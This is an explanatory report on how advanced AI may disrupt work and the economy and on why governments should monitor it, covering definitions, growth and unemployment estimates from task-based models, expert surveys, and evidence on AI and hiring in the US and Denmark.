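# Societal disruption from advanced AI and the case for government monitoring

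## What do disruption, monitoring and foresight mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as reading, writing, planning or finding faults in software. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, such systems have spread into offices, schools and homes. Economists, technologists and officials disagree about how much AI will change society. Some expect a modest gain in productivity, while others expect much office work to disappear within a few years. Meanwhile, governments have to set budgets, train workers and write laws. One proposal is that they should regularly track what AI can do and how it is affecting society, much as they track prices or disease, and systematically consider several possible futures. Terms central to the debate over this proposal, such as disruption, monitoring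 and foresight, are used more loosely in everyday speech.

### Advanced AI

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems that are as capable as the best anyone has built, or nearly so. A spam filter or a chess program doesn't qualify because it does only one job. The definition includes agents, which take a goal, break it into steps and carry out the steps with software tools, without a person approving each one.

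The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a shift from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents. Suppose a company's payroll program has begun to underpay some night-shift staff. An early chatbot could have told an engineer how to look for the fault, but the engineer would have had to find and fix it. An agent asked to find the cause reads the code, finds that a recent change mishandles shifts that cross midnight, writes a correction, tests it on last month's records and reports back. A common measure of this shift is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

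Systems behind the frontier also matter. The Government Office for Science looks only at the most capable general-purpose systems when it scores capability, but it includes cheaper and more specialised ones when it considers adoption, because many firms will use them.

### Societal disruption

Business writers usually use "disruption" in the sense of the management theorist Clayton Christensen, for newcomers that overturn established firms with products that those firms' customers at first consider worse. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster argued in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021) that this sense is too narrow for technologies that upset institutions, values and social relations. Hopster describes social disruption, which can be good or bad, as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or an entrenched state of affairs. The paper gives seven criteria for how disruptive a technology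 is, including the depth, range and pace of its impacts and how hard they are to reverse.

For government planning, societal disruption should be defined narrowly, as change in work, income, security or public life that is faster or larger than people and institutions can absorb without serious loss. Its severity depends on how large and fast the change is, and how much it falls on particular people or places.

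Size is the simplest of these, and means how many jobs, how much income or how many frauds are involved. Speed matters as much. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) gives a base case in which AI displaces 6–7% of American workers, roughly ten million people. Ten million lost jobs come to about 28,000 a month if spread over thirty years, and about 278,000 a month if spread over three. For comparison, American employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in October 2025 and 1.7 million in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025, 2026).

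The slow loss would be indistinguishable from that ordinary variation, and employers could manage much of it by not replacing people who retire. The fast loss would raise monthly layoffs by about a sixth for three years. The unemployment rate would rise by about two percentage points a year if none of those people found other work, but many would. Goldman Sachs expects a rise of only 0.6 points if the transition takes a decade, though its economist Joseph Briggs warns of much larger effects if the losses come early.

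*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain one way that faster AI adoption could do more harm even if the same number of people lose their jobs in the end. In the model, AI takes over a fixed share of routine tasks, ī, along an S-shaped curve whose steepness is the speed of adoption, κ. The flow of displaced workers peaks at īκ/4, so a tenfold rise in κ multiplies the peak by ten but leaves the total unchanged. Displaced workers queue for retraining, which can take only a limited number at a time. As the queue lengthens and wages in the remaining jobs fall, more people leave the labour force for good.

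The result depends on that last step. If people gave up at a constant rate, however long the queue and however low the wages, fast and slow transitions would end with the same number permanently out of work. So the model shows how speed could cause lasting damage, but it doesn't measure how much. It also shows why the definition of disruption mentions what institutions can absorb, since with more retraining capacity, the same wave of displacement produces lower peak unemployment and fewer permanent exits. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion for trade and technology in general. When workers are slow to adjust, gradual shocks do less harm in the short run to those who lose out.

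A shock can be severe when it is concentrated in a few places, even if the national total looks small. The best-studied case is the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs as imports from China grew. The Minneapolis Fed's *Old jobs, new jobs* recounts that some places were hit much harder than others because manufacturing clusters in particular regions. Economists had expected workers who lost their jobs to move to where there was work. According to *AI versus the China Shock*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, this didn't happen in certain manufacturing towns of the Midwest and South, and health and family life there deteriorated.

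Even town-level averages can hide such damage. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in nearly twenty years of data that employment in the most exposed places did recover, but almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first American jobs there. Workers who were there before the shock never fully regained their earnings. A government that tracked only local job totals would have seen the recovery and missed these workers' losses.

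### From capability to outcome

In public debate about AI, people often go straight from a test result to a prediction of job losses. They skip the separate questions of what AI can do, who adopts it, which tasks change, and who gains or loses.

If an AI system can read an insurance claim for storm damage, check it against the policy and draft a decision as well as a trained claims handler, it has a capability. A capability evaluation is a structured test that establishes this. The insurer may still not use the system, because its records sit in an old database or its lawyers fear wrongful refusals. Adoption means actual use by firms, workers or households, and it depends on much besides the system's quality. In *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, the economist Yong Suk Lee (2026) lists costs, complementary investments, available data, managers' beliefs and workers'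 acceptance among the factors.

If the company does adopt the system, the handlers draft less, check more, and spend longer on the phone with customers who dispute a decision. The company may then dismiss handlers, stop hiring juniors, or take on more business with the same staff. The savings may go to shareholders, to customers through lower premiums, or to the remaining handlers through higher pay. Economists look for the economy-wide gains in total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it can rise even when particular groups lose.

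Two terms in this chain, exposure and displacement, cause most of the confusion. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours because AI does the work. The two can differ widely. Goldman Sachs finds that AI could automate tasks making up 25% of American work hours, but in its base case AI displaces 6–7% of workers over ten years. A headline that reports the exposure figure as an unemployment forecast is misleading because it leaves out most of the steps in the chain.

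Even specialists define displacement differently. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training workers for AI, defines it as the net fall in demand for labour, after subtracting the work that higher productivity creates. A gross count of lost jobs will be higher, so two studies can report different levels of displacement for the same events.

The Government Office for Science had the same difficulty when it revised its work on AI's future. The 2023 version put job losses under adoption. The 2026 version scores labour displacement separately, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. It also allows for a future in which AI systems are highly capable but adoption is low because laws, habits or limited access hold firms back.

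Later links in the chain can also affect earlier ones. A firm that cannot find enough staff has a reason to buy AI, so adoption may result from a labour shortage as well as cause a surplus. Lee points out that a simple correlation between AI use and employment therefore cannot show which caused the other. Anyone tracking AI's effects on work needs evidence for each link, rather than inferring one from another.

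### Measurement and monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic distinguish measurement from monitoring. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time so that changes can be noticed and reported to the people who make decisions.

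Inflation monitoring is a familiar parallel. Every month, a statistical office prices a comparable basket of goods and publishes the result on a fixed date. Repeating the measurement shows when prices begin to rise faster, which a single measurement can't, so a central bank can respond. The inflation rate is an indicator, a quantity that officials track regularly because it signals a change that matters for policy. Some countries attach a trigger to it, a level agreed in advance at which a stated action follows. In the United Kingdom, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why.

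AI systems have been measured more than they have been monitored. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 study that tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that their performance varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response, so the published result no longer described the current product. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both were audits at a single point in time, whereas monitoring would have meant repeating the tests as the products changed.

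AI is harder to measure than inflation because it has no equally settled unit. Prices come in a common unit, and statisticians have long practice in keeping a basket of goods comparable from year to year. Lee contrasts AI with industrial robots, which officials can count and sort by function. A single AI model may be used to write software in one firm and answer customers in another, and it may improve between two surveys.

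The idea that governments should monitor technology predates current AI systems. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the consequences of new technologies, and withdrew its funding in 1995. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) set out to design a forecasting system that would run continuously and detect technologies few people were yet writing about. Whittlestone and Clark applied the idea to AI in 2021, proposing that governments build much of the monitoring capacity themselves. Public bodies now do parts of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. By June 2026, the UK was also preparing an AI Economics Institute.

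### Deep uncertainty, forecasts and scenarios

An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate from long records roughly how many will. This is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known well enough to set a price. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. People disagree in all these ways about AI's effect on society. Experts dispute how quickly new AI capabilities will be adopted, how likely mass unemployment is, and how to weigh cheap legal advice against the livelihoods of junior lawyers.

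According to the Government Office for Science, collecting more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. This is true of what the world will look like in 2040, which no survey can tell us today. Monitoring is still useful, because data can show how many firms use AI this year and, as the years pass, can rule out some futures and show that others are more likely. RAND recommends methods for finding policies that work tolerably across many futures and that governments can adjust as new information arrives. These methods depend on someone collecting that information.

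The distinction between risk and deep uncertainty also applies to forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that US unemployment would rise to 4.5% during the year, and anyone can check that against the official figure. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, used to test policies. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 and declined to say how likely each was.

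Two of the five scenarios assume the same trajectory of AI capability. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", firms push people out of most tasks, large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad. A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages can ask whether its plans would work in both scenarios without having to predict which will happen. Events cannot prove a scenario wrong in the way they can a forecast, so a scenario is useful for exposing weaknesses in a plan.

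Scenarios are one method of technology foresight, the organised study of how technologies may develop and what that would mean for policy. Another is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), written for civil servants, describes a search for "weak signals" that begin as background noise and may later form part of a pattern. Horizon scanning looks for developments that nobody has thought to measure yet, whereas monitoring follows quantities already considered important, such as the share of firms using AI.

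## How large could the economic disruption be?

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ more than a hundredfold. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, calculates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. In a model that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published the same year, growth reaches 18% a year in one scenario, according to a table in the economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). The two growth estimates rest on much the same picture of how an economy works and differ in a few of the numbers used. Views on unemployment also differ widely. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect a US rate of 5% in 2030, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push it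 to 10–20% within five years.

### Adding up the tasks

The task-based model treats everything an economy produces as the result of many separate tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a paralegal reviews a contract for $60 and an AI system does it equally well for $35. The firm switches and saves $25 on each review. The paralegal loses that task, but cheaper legal services attract more customers, and some of the extra demand is for work that people still do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), summarising earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, notes that total demand for labour can fall or rise, depending on which effect is stronger.

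Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to get from individual tasks to the whole economy. Under this theorem, when something becomes cheaper, total costs fall by roughly the percentage fall in its price times its share of spending. If fuel makes up 5% of a haulier's costs and its price falls by 20%, the haulier's total costs fall by 1%.

Acemoglu's version multiplies four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them with the values Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula, also in 2024. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's result would change if only that row's input were replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value.

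| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Average cost saving from AI | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

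Multiplying Acemoglu's first two numbers gives 4.6%, the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years. Multiplying the other two gives 14.4%, the average cost saving on those tasks after adjusting the labour saving for labour's share of the cost. The product of these two results is 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even this was too high and lowered it to 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and he expected later uses to be harder. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times as large. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply.

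AI progress since 2024 has made two of Acemoglu's inputs out of date. One is the 27% time saving, which came from experiments with early chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeated the calculation after testing newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, so they needed 55% of the time, a saving of 45%. With that change alone, Acemoglu's formula gives a ten-year gain of 1.1%. The paper also assumes that each year of model progress cuts the time for a task by a further 8%. After five years, the saving would reach 64% and the ten-year gain would be about 1.6%. The tested tasks suit AI well, so the average saving across all exposed work is probably smaller.

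The other outdated input is the 20% exposure figure. It comes from 2023 ratings of which tasks a model such as GPT-4 could speed up, made before agents could carry out long jobs on their own. The true share must now be higher, but there is no agreed figure.

The share of tasks worth automating is harder to update. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of exposed tasks in which a firm would save money by replacing people with image-recognition software. Better AI makes more uses profitable, but profitability also depends on a firm's size, its data and the cost of changing how it works, and tests of an AI model measure none of these. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so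 far.

Another objection, from the essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's whole macroeconomic effect but leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research. Cheaper contract review saves firms money once, whereas faster discovery could raise growth year after year.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the task-based model to include research, unemployment and the movement of workers between occupations. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper through its own institute. The economists present three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. The figures below come from the paper, the MIT Stone Center's comparison and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

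| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the extreme one has GDP growing by 15% a year by 2030. So one model can produce most of the range of published estimates. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does less than a third of the economy's work. The highest estimates assume that AI can do nearly all of that work.

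### When AI can do nearly all work

In an ordinary economy, investment has diminishing returns. If workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital 40%, a standard growth model implies that doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 32%, because the number of workers stays the same. The next doubling adds the same percentage but costs twice as much. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going for long.

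If AI and robots can do all the work that people do, this limit disappears. Doubling the number of machines also doubles the effective workforce, so output doubles. Part of that output can go into building more machines, and growth can settle at a much higher rate than before.

For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to improve technology as well. New ideas now depend on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, and later advances tend to take more research than earlier ones. If computers can do research, a richer economy can expand its research by building more computers. The discoveries raise output, which pays for more computers. If this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before.

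Suppose the economy took twenty years to double, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before. It would double infinitely many times within forty years. Economists call this mathematical result a singularity. No real economy could reach it, because energy, materials or politics would limit growth first. Even so, some economists take the early part of the curve seriously. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2024 review Karger and colleagues summarise, put the chance of growth far above historical rates by 2100 at about 50%, if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

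*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research institute Epoch AI, ties this feedback to computing power. It assumes, as Korinek and Suh do, that AI systems trained with more computing power can do more complex tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with total computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. In the simulation, investment in computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The timing depends heavily on the unknown amount of computing power needed to train AI for essentially every task in the economy.

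Faster growth can raise or lower wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves on to more complex ones, while people move into the tasks that remain. As long as investment keeps pace, people have more and better equipment, and wages rise. If automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for too few tasks, and wages fall. If AI can eventually do every task that people can do, wages collapse, by about 85% in the scenario in Cunningham's table. Nobody is unemployed in that scenario, because wages fall until firms are willing to hire everyone. But if there are always more complex tasks for people to move into, wages may rise forever.

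The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, can fall while pay rises if total income grows enough. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops from 60% to 45% and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Workers as a group would then receive about 1% less than if AI had never arrived and their share had stayed at 60% (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594, compared with 0.60), and owners of capital would receive the whole gain. Wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) would be 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in all other occupations would be 34% higher.

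Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about pay. They prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, and estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. More automation should therefore raise wages by lowering the labour share. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These results are compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse, because once the labour share is below the level at which wages are highest, further automation lowers wages. The evidence for a benefit comes from decades in which automation was gradual and partial, so we can infer little from it about AI that can do nearly everything.

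### The hardest tasks as a limit

The main objection to the high estimates is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit growth in output. Suppose settling a claim for a storm-damaged roof takes ten hours, eight for desk work and two for inspecting the roof. If AI does all the desk work instantly, each claim still takes two hours, so the insurer's staff can settle at most five times as many claims. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work and the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*).

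Proportions in a real economy are more flexible than this. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily firms and customers switch to something when its relative price falls. When the elasticity is below one, a task that becomes cheaper also shrinks as a share of spending. A growing share then goes to work that AI has not improved, and that work determines how fast the economy grows. The economist Charles Jones, who has developed this argument in several papers, calls the tasks that AI has not improved weak links.

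Korinek, Jones and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, though published estimates range from below one to above one. In their model, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because laboratories still need people to do physical work.

The formula used to argue that bottlenecks cap the gains from AI also shows that the cap rises as AI does more of the work. The limit is a fivefold gain when AI does 80% of the work, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. The potential gain therefore depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Korinek is also a co-author of that paper. The scenarios paper says that its own estimate of the research effect is probably too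 low because it leaves out some of the feedback.

The objection is therefore more convincing for the next few years than for the next few decades, because physical work, building power plants and reorganising firms all take time. Over a longer period, it holds only if some important tasks cannot be automated at all, or if customers insist on having a person do them. A bottleneck on growth also would not protect everyone's job. The roofing inspector becomes more valuable when desk work costs nothing, but the people who used to do the desk work may still have to find other work.

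### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys show which of these arguments specialists find persuasive. Leading American economists polled by the Clark Center in 2025 mostly agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were unsure of its size. Karger and colleagues ran a much more detailed survey from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public.

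Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant; 47% to the moderate one, in which it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days; and 14% to the rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They still expected GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year in the second half of the 2020s, barely above the recent average of 2.4%.

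The forecasts are higher and more spread out under rapid progress. Each range in the table runs from the group's median 10th-percentile forecast to its median 90th-percentile forecast, so a typical member would give the outcome roughly an 80% chance of falling within it.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
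| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists predict a fall to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, equivalent to about ten million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of national wealth by 2050 in this scenario, up from 71%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, notes that wealth in the United States was last that concentrated in 1939. These changes would be large, but all have precedents, and no group's median forecast comes near the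 30% annual growth that some theorists discuss.

The economists' most common reason for caution was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The survey also showed historical growth rates beside the questions, which the researchers acknowledge may have drawn answers towards those rates. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults different questions, such as when AI will be able to do particular tasks and how widely people will use it. They ran the median answers through their model, which produced GDP about 8% higher by 2030, or roughly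 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the other survey, members of the public asked directly for a growth rate said 2.4%, the same as the recent average. The samples and methods differ, but people who expect a lot from AI seem either not to carry this through to their economic forecasts or to doubt that the economy will respond as the model assumes.

The probabilities for AI progress may also be out of date, since the survey closed in February 2026. A separate expert panel that month already gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

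Later statements by economists differ. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that hundreds of economists made that declaration in July 2026. Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected continued growth, and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. That would be a disruption from AI falling short of investors' hopes. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues leave out this and other financial shocks.

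### Speed and concentration

Studies of past layoffs show how much harm each lost job does, which forecasts of GDP or total job losses do not. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the 1980s and found that their long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. Most had found new jobs, but at lower pay.

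Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, 2011) showed this using decades of American earnings records. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Recessions differ from automation because demand for the old jobs may return when a recession ends. But the comparison suggests that the same number of layoffs could reduce each worker's earnings by about twice as much if AI caused them quickly enough to raise unemployment.

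In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range until growth reaches about twice the normal rate. If growth exceeds the fastest on record, job prospects for office workers deteriorate. In the extreme scenario, with unemployment at nearly 12%, about twenty million Americans would be out of work in 2030, compared with around fifteen million at the worst point after the 2008 financial crisis.

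The model probably understates the harm of such a scenario. It assumes that displaced workers who find a job in another occupation immediately earn the going wage there, with no penalty for lost experience, unlike in Pennsylvania. It also leaves out the further job losses caused when unemployed people spend less.

Job losses that are small nationally can do serious local damage, as the China shock showed. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that import competition from China had reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most 200,000 jobs a year, far fewer than American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns and did lasting harm there. Similarly, even if AI raises productivity only slightly, as Acemoglu estimates, the adjustment may not be mild if the people who lose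 from it live in the same places or work in the same few occupations.

Korinek and colleagues cannot say where such losses would fall, because their model has no regions and only two groups of workers, and everyone in a group earns the same wage. They list region, age and skill among the features to add to the model.

### Which assumptions drive the spread

To test what forecasters disagree about, Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect the economy accounted for 16%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. These results do not support Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and much less about economics.

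The economists disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The middle half of them put the chance of the slow scenario between 17% and 60%. But their median growth forecast rose only from 2.0% under slow progress to 3.3% under rapid progress, so this disagreement had little effect on the growth they expected. The team acknowledges that the survey may have missed the industry's most extreme views. The survey's rapid scenario also combined robots with software, so respondents could have interpreted it in different ways. Disagreement about AI's capabilities may still explain much of the gap between the industry's forecasts and the economists'. But even with perfect tests of AI systems, the economists would disagree about adoption, new jobs and how quickly displaced workers find them.

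In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share of tasks that AI affects is 2.5 times as large as in their modest scenario, its use in those tasks is 3 times as large, and the saving per use is 2.7 times as large. The simple formula multiplies these inputs, so the productivity gain is twenty times as large, about 14.4% instead of 0.72%. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but firms and workers used it for only 20% of the relevant work instead of 60%, the gain would fall from 14.4% to 4.8%.

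Governments can track these three inputs through capability tests, surveys of firms and workplace experiments. They can also track how often AI replaces people instead of assisting them, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. They will find it much harder to observe in advance how well cheap AI work will substitute for other work, or whether some tasks will always need people, because evidence on those questions will build up only as automation proceeds.

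In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the divergence in outcomes comes after 2027. Small effects on national employment and output in 2026 are therefore consistent with either a modest scenario or the early stages of an extreme one. Changes in what AI can do and how firms use it will probably show which is happening sooner than GDP or the unemployment rate will.

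## What has AI done to jobs and output so far?

By late 2026, economists had found no widespread job losses from AI. They did find that firms were hiring fewer young people in occupations such as software development and customer service, but they disagreed about how much of this AI had caused. Some firms had become more productive after adopting AI, but national statistics showed no clear gain.

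### Employment as a whole

The American labour market looked calm in autumn 2026. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that employers laid off or discharged 1% of workers in October, close to historic lows. Unemployment was 4.1%. Job openings rose that month, and much of the rise came from finance and professional services, where AI can do a lot of the work. But hiring was also slow, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November.

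National employment totals can hide losses in some occupations if others are growing. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, therefore tracks the share of workers in each occupation, known as the occupational mix. Large-scale automation should shrink the share of workers in the jobs most at risk, according to its researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's first report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the speed-up had begun before AI came into wide use. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

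The occupational mix can miss changes within an occupation. If software firms stop hiring juniors but keep their senior programmers, the share of programmers in the workforce will barely move at first. The official household survey is also too small to give reliable figures for young people in particular occupations.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) avoided the problem of small samples by using anonymised records from the payroll company ADP. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on the 2023 ratings that Acemoglu also used.

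Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the gap is still widening. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

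The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers in both exposed and other occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude as automation, where the model does a task, or augmentation, where it helps a person do it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation (roughly the typical difference between occupations). The effect shrank with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more augmentation. This difference between automation and augmentation is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously affect automated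 work more than augmented work. However, the evidence depends on usage data from a single AI company.

The 19% figure probably does not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the firms in the sample employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment at the ADP firms grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey, the gap was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

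In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the official survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than the rest. Some of that difference may be an artefact of the Census Bureau's 2024 change to how it weights the survey. But some young people who would once have joined a large firm may also have found similar work in a hospital or a small business.

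Young people may also be settling for worse-paid work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by field of study. Those from the most AI-exposed fields were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and their earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change in base pay. Both results can be true if employers pay the same for a given job but fewer graduates get the better-paid jobs.

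### Evidence from Denmark

Denmark has unusually good data because official registers link workers to their employers and wages. It also has the European Union's highest share of firms using AI, at 41%.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to administrative records. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users and non-users did not differ in earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. But the work itself had changed for some users. In supportive workplaces, one in five had taken on new tasks such as reviewing AI output, according to a summary from the research institute RFBerlin. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

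*Prompting Change*, by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank, linked a survey of about 4,000 firms to monthly records of some 800,000 workers between 2018 and 2025. It compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Two years later, employment at the adopters was about 8% below what their earlier growth implied, while average pay had not changed. Most of the shortfall was among people under 30 and the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring.

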